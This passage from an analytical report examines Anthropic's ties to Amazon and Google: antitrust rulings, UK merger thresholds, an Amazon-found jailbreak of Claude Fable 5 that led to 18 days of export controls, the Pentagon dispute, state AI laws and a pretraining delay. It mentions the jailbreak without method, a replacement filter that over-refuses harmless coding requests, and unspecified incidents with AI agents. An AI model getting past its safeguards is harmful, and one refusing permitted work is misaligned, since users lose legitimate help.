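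Mehta rejected the notice requirement in September 2025 because it was unrelated to Google's illegal conduct. He also refused to order the sale of Chrome, but barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and certain AI products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025 and lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). It therefore did not require Google to notify the Justice Department before making its 2026 investments.

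Anthropic's filings show how much it valued Google's backing in early 2025. The argument it made in them would be weaker today, because Anthropic has plenty of cash and Google could sell its shares gradually on the stock market.

### The argument over the deals, and the investments of 2026

Before the FTC study began, Khan warned in a May 2023 New York Times essay, which FTC staff quote, that a few powerful companies control the "raw materials" of AI, including cloud services and computing power. She wrote that these companies could use that control to choose the winners, by shutting out companies that depend on them or treating those companies unfairly.

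Defenders answer that the deals created a competitor to OpenAI and Google by giving Anthropic the capital and chips to build its models. The FTC study offers some support for this view. It reported that some developers received discounts well beyond certain publicly advertised rates, along with engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers.

But those benefits went to developers that the cloud companies chose to back. In late 2023, other developers were waiting months to rent AI chips. The defence explains how Anthropic became a serious competitor, but it gives little reason to think a newcomer without such a partner could do the same.

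No competition authority is known to have opened a review of the 2026 investments. An FTC inquiry into AI safety that year does not concern the stakes, nor does a September 2026 lawsuit in which chatbot subscribers accuse Anthropic, Google and other developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. American law generally requires advance notice of large purchases of voting shares, but Amazon and Google buy non-voting stock.

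Anthropic's UK turnover, which was too low for the CMA to review Amazon's partnership in 2024, is probably now above the threshold. The threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but that is only about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If the CMA took up a new Amazon investment, it would probably have to decide whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic, a question it left open in 2024. The CMA has only four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the important facts emerge, whichever is later. For Google's share purchase of 20 November 2026, that period runs until at least March 2027.

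## When Anthropic and its investors wanted different things

The sharpest conflict so far between Anthropic and one of its investors falls outside these inquiries. In June 2026 Amazon warned the US government about a weakness in Anthropic's newest model. A day later the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models from all customers.

### Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5

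Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It put Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way past some of those safeguards.

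Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought it up during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. This account relies partly on two people familiar with Amazon.

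At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of 12 June differ. One official said the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. The export controls arrived at 5.21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

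In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to comply but objected to recalling a widely used product over one narrow jailbreak. It said other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The statement did not mention Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei made the same case about the jailbreak in several calls with senior officials.

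An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", but declined to give details. That statement is hard to reconcile with the account that Jassy raised the matter himself. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the jailbreak and denied that its earlier disputes with the government had played any part.

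The controls lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised officials more early access to its models and began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.

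There is a good case that Amazon was giving a responsible warning. It told Anthropic as well as the government, other companies shared its concern, and a cloud provider with public-sector customers has reason to report a possible security risk. Amazon also had a lot to lose, since each 1 per cent off Anthropic's valuation would have cut the value of its stake by more than $1 billion. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had filed confidentially for its IPO. Officials' worries also extended beyond Anthropic. DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

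The less charitable reading is that Amazon harmed a partner with which it competes. Amazon sells its own models and had agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, so it stood to gain something if customers left Anthropic. Jassy took the finding to a cabinet member two days after the launch, before Anthropic had a fix. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. But she was criticizing the government, and no public evidence shows that Jassy asked for export controls.

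The first reading fits the known facts better, but on either reading Amazon used no power it held as a shareholder. It needed only access to the model and to senior officials, which other large companies also have. Anthropic kept the models on sale until it received a legal order. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Amazon controls Anthropic. It is good evidence that a partner can do Anthropic serious commercial harm without using shareholder votes, and the Trust and the founders' majority offer no protection against that.

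### The Pentagon dispute

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

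Amazon and Google wanted to keep selling Claude and to keep the Pentagon as a customer, and they did both. In March they said their cloud customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to defence. In May, Google and Amazon's cloud division were among the companies that agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. They neither punished Anthropic for its stand nor joined it, and they took defence work that Anthropic could not get because of its limits.

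凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, quotes anonymous investors who complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives, including on the Pentagon clash. One called him more a religious leader than a chief executive. These investors may not include Amazon or Google. Their complaints suggest that investors gave advice and that Amodei felt free to ignore it, even on a dispute serious enough for Anthropic to list as a risk in its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It is not known what he would have done if a supplier had threatened to withhold chips.

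### Safety laws

Anthropic has also taken a different side from its investors, or from trade groups they support, on state laws.

| Law | Anthropic | Google, Amazon and trade groups | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Google and trade groups opposed it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Endorsed it | Trade groups opposed it | In force since January 2026 |
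| RAISE Act, New York | Co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early version; the company supported the final one | Trade groups opposed it | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed. After lawmakers weakened it, Amodei wrote to California's governor in August 2024 that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 is milder and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by Amazon and Google among others, lobbied against both bills. Because the group represents many members, its position is only a rough guide to how strongly either company felt.

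Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. The law required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. Even so, a company that let its investors set its policy would not have endorsed the law.

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices, and which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Anthropic's position then looked less distinct from its investors'. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responds that the text put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law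 should mainly set a minimum, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Large technology companies generally prefer one national rule to many state ones, but Anthropic might prefer that too, and nothing public suggests that Amazon or Google were involved in the draft.

### Delaying the next model

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and usually uses the most computing power. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to prevent theft of its weights, the files that contain what it has learned. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training by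 early September after incidents involving their AI agents. Amodei wrote that the new delay was not prompted by an incident.

Anthropic owes its suppliers the same amount whether it trains or waits. Its obligations average about $8 billion over six weeks, and the Amazon and Google minimums would make up roughly $3 billion of that if spread evenly over their terms. These obligations are not the cost of the delay, because Anthropic can still use the chips to serve customers, run experiments or refine the models it already has.

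The larger cost is the revenue lost if the next model reaches customers late. If that model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $800 million in sales at the third-quarter rate, which Anthropic can easily afford after the IPO. Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. That could cost more because it keeps finished products off the market.

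Outside forecasters doubt that the delay will slow AI much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He considers Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research more important. He estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up.

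A reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing Anthropic's original training schedule.

Another reason the delay is a weak test of Anthropic's independence from Amazon and Google is that both companies collect their minimum payments regardless. A six-week wait therefore costs them little and gives them almost no reason to object. A delay long enough for Anthropic to miss the revenue targets attached to Google's remaining $10 billion would be a harder test.

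### Fixed bills and commercial pressure

Large compute bills may push Anthropic to sell more and build faster even if no investor tells it to. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute commitments remain. Growth makes those commitments easier to meet. Zinner reports that compute costs fell as a share of revenue because sales grew faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already ordered. If sales stalled, that share would rise.

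Anthropic needs that growth. In the year from the end of September 2026, it owes suppliers slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the obligations Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, or more than $100 billion a year on average. Anthropic's cash would cover a bad year, but several years of flat revenue would force it to raise more money or renegotiate. Amazon and Google account for only part of the total, so much of this pressure comes from other suppliers.

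Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has argued that Anthropic's conduct already reflects such priorities. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his complaints, which include $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy. That version dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risks. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay shows that this conclusion was too strong, at least for a short pause.

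Amodei replied to Calvin at length. He called the compute deals and research spending ordinary business that predated his appeal for a slower pace, and defended the new safety policy as necessary flexibility. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money:

- strict filters on biological questions
- the delayed release of Mythos
- the refusal to sell to companies based in China
- the fight with the Pentagon

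Several of these are real sacrifices, though Mowshowitz thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in some cases.

Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial demands, according to the blog essay *Two Anthropics*. He defends accepting that pressure with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". If Anthropic builds AI responsibly and succeeds, he argues, competitors will copy its practices to attract staff and customers. For example, he says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. He believes this works best if Anthropic leads the field, but concedes that leading also speeds the field up.

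*Two Anthropics* objects that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their revenue. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points to Amodei's admission that the strategy still works to some extent from second place. If it does, the need to lead is a weaker reason to buy so much compute. Amodei's reply explains why Anthropic chose to take on these bills but does not show that the company could slow down for long while paying them.

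Amazon and Google are better placed to withstand a slowdown at Anthropic. Google has its own models and a stake in SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary develops the Grok models, and Amazon has invested in OpenAI. If only Anthropic slowed down, some of its customers would probably move to products that Amazon and Google also profit from. Amodei wants a federal law that would slow all the leading developers together, so that a company would not lose customers to its rivals by waiting.
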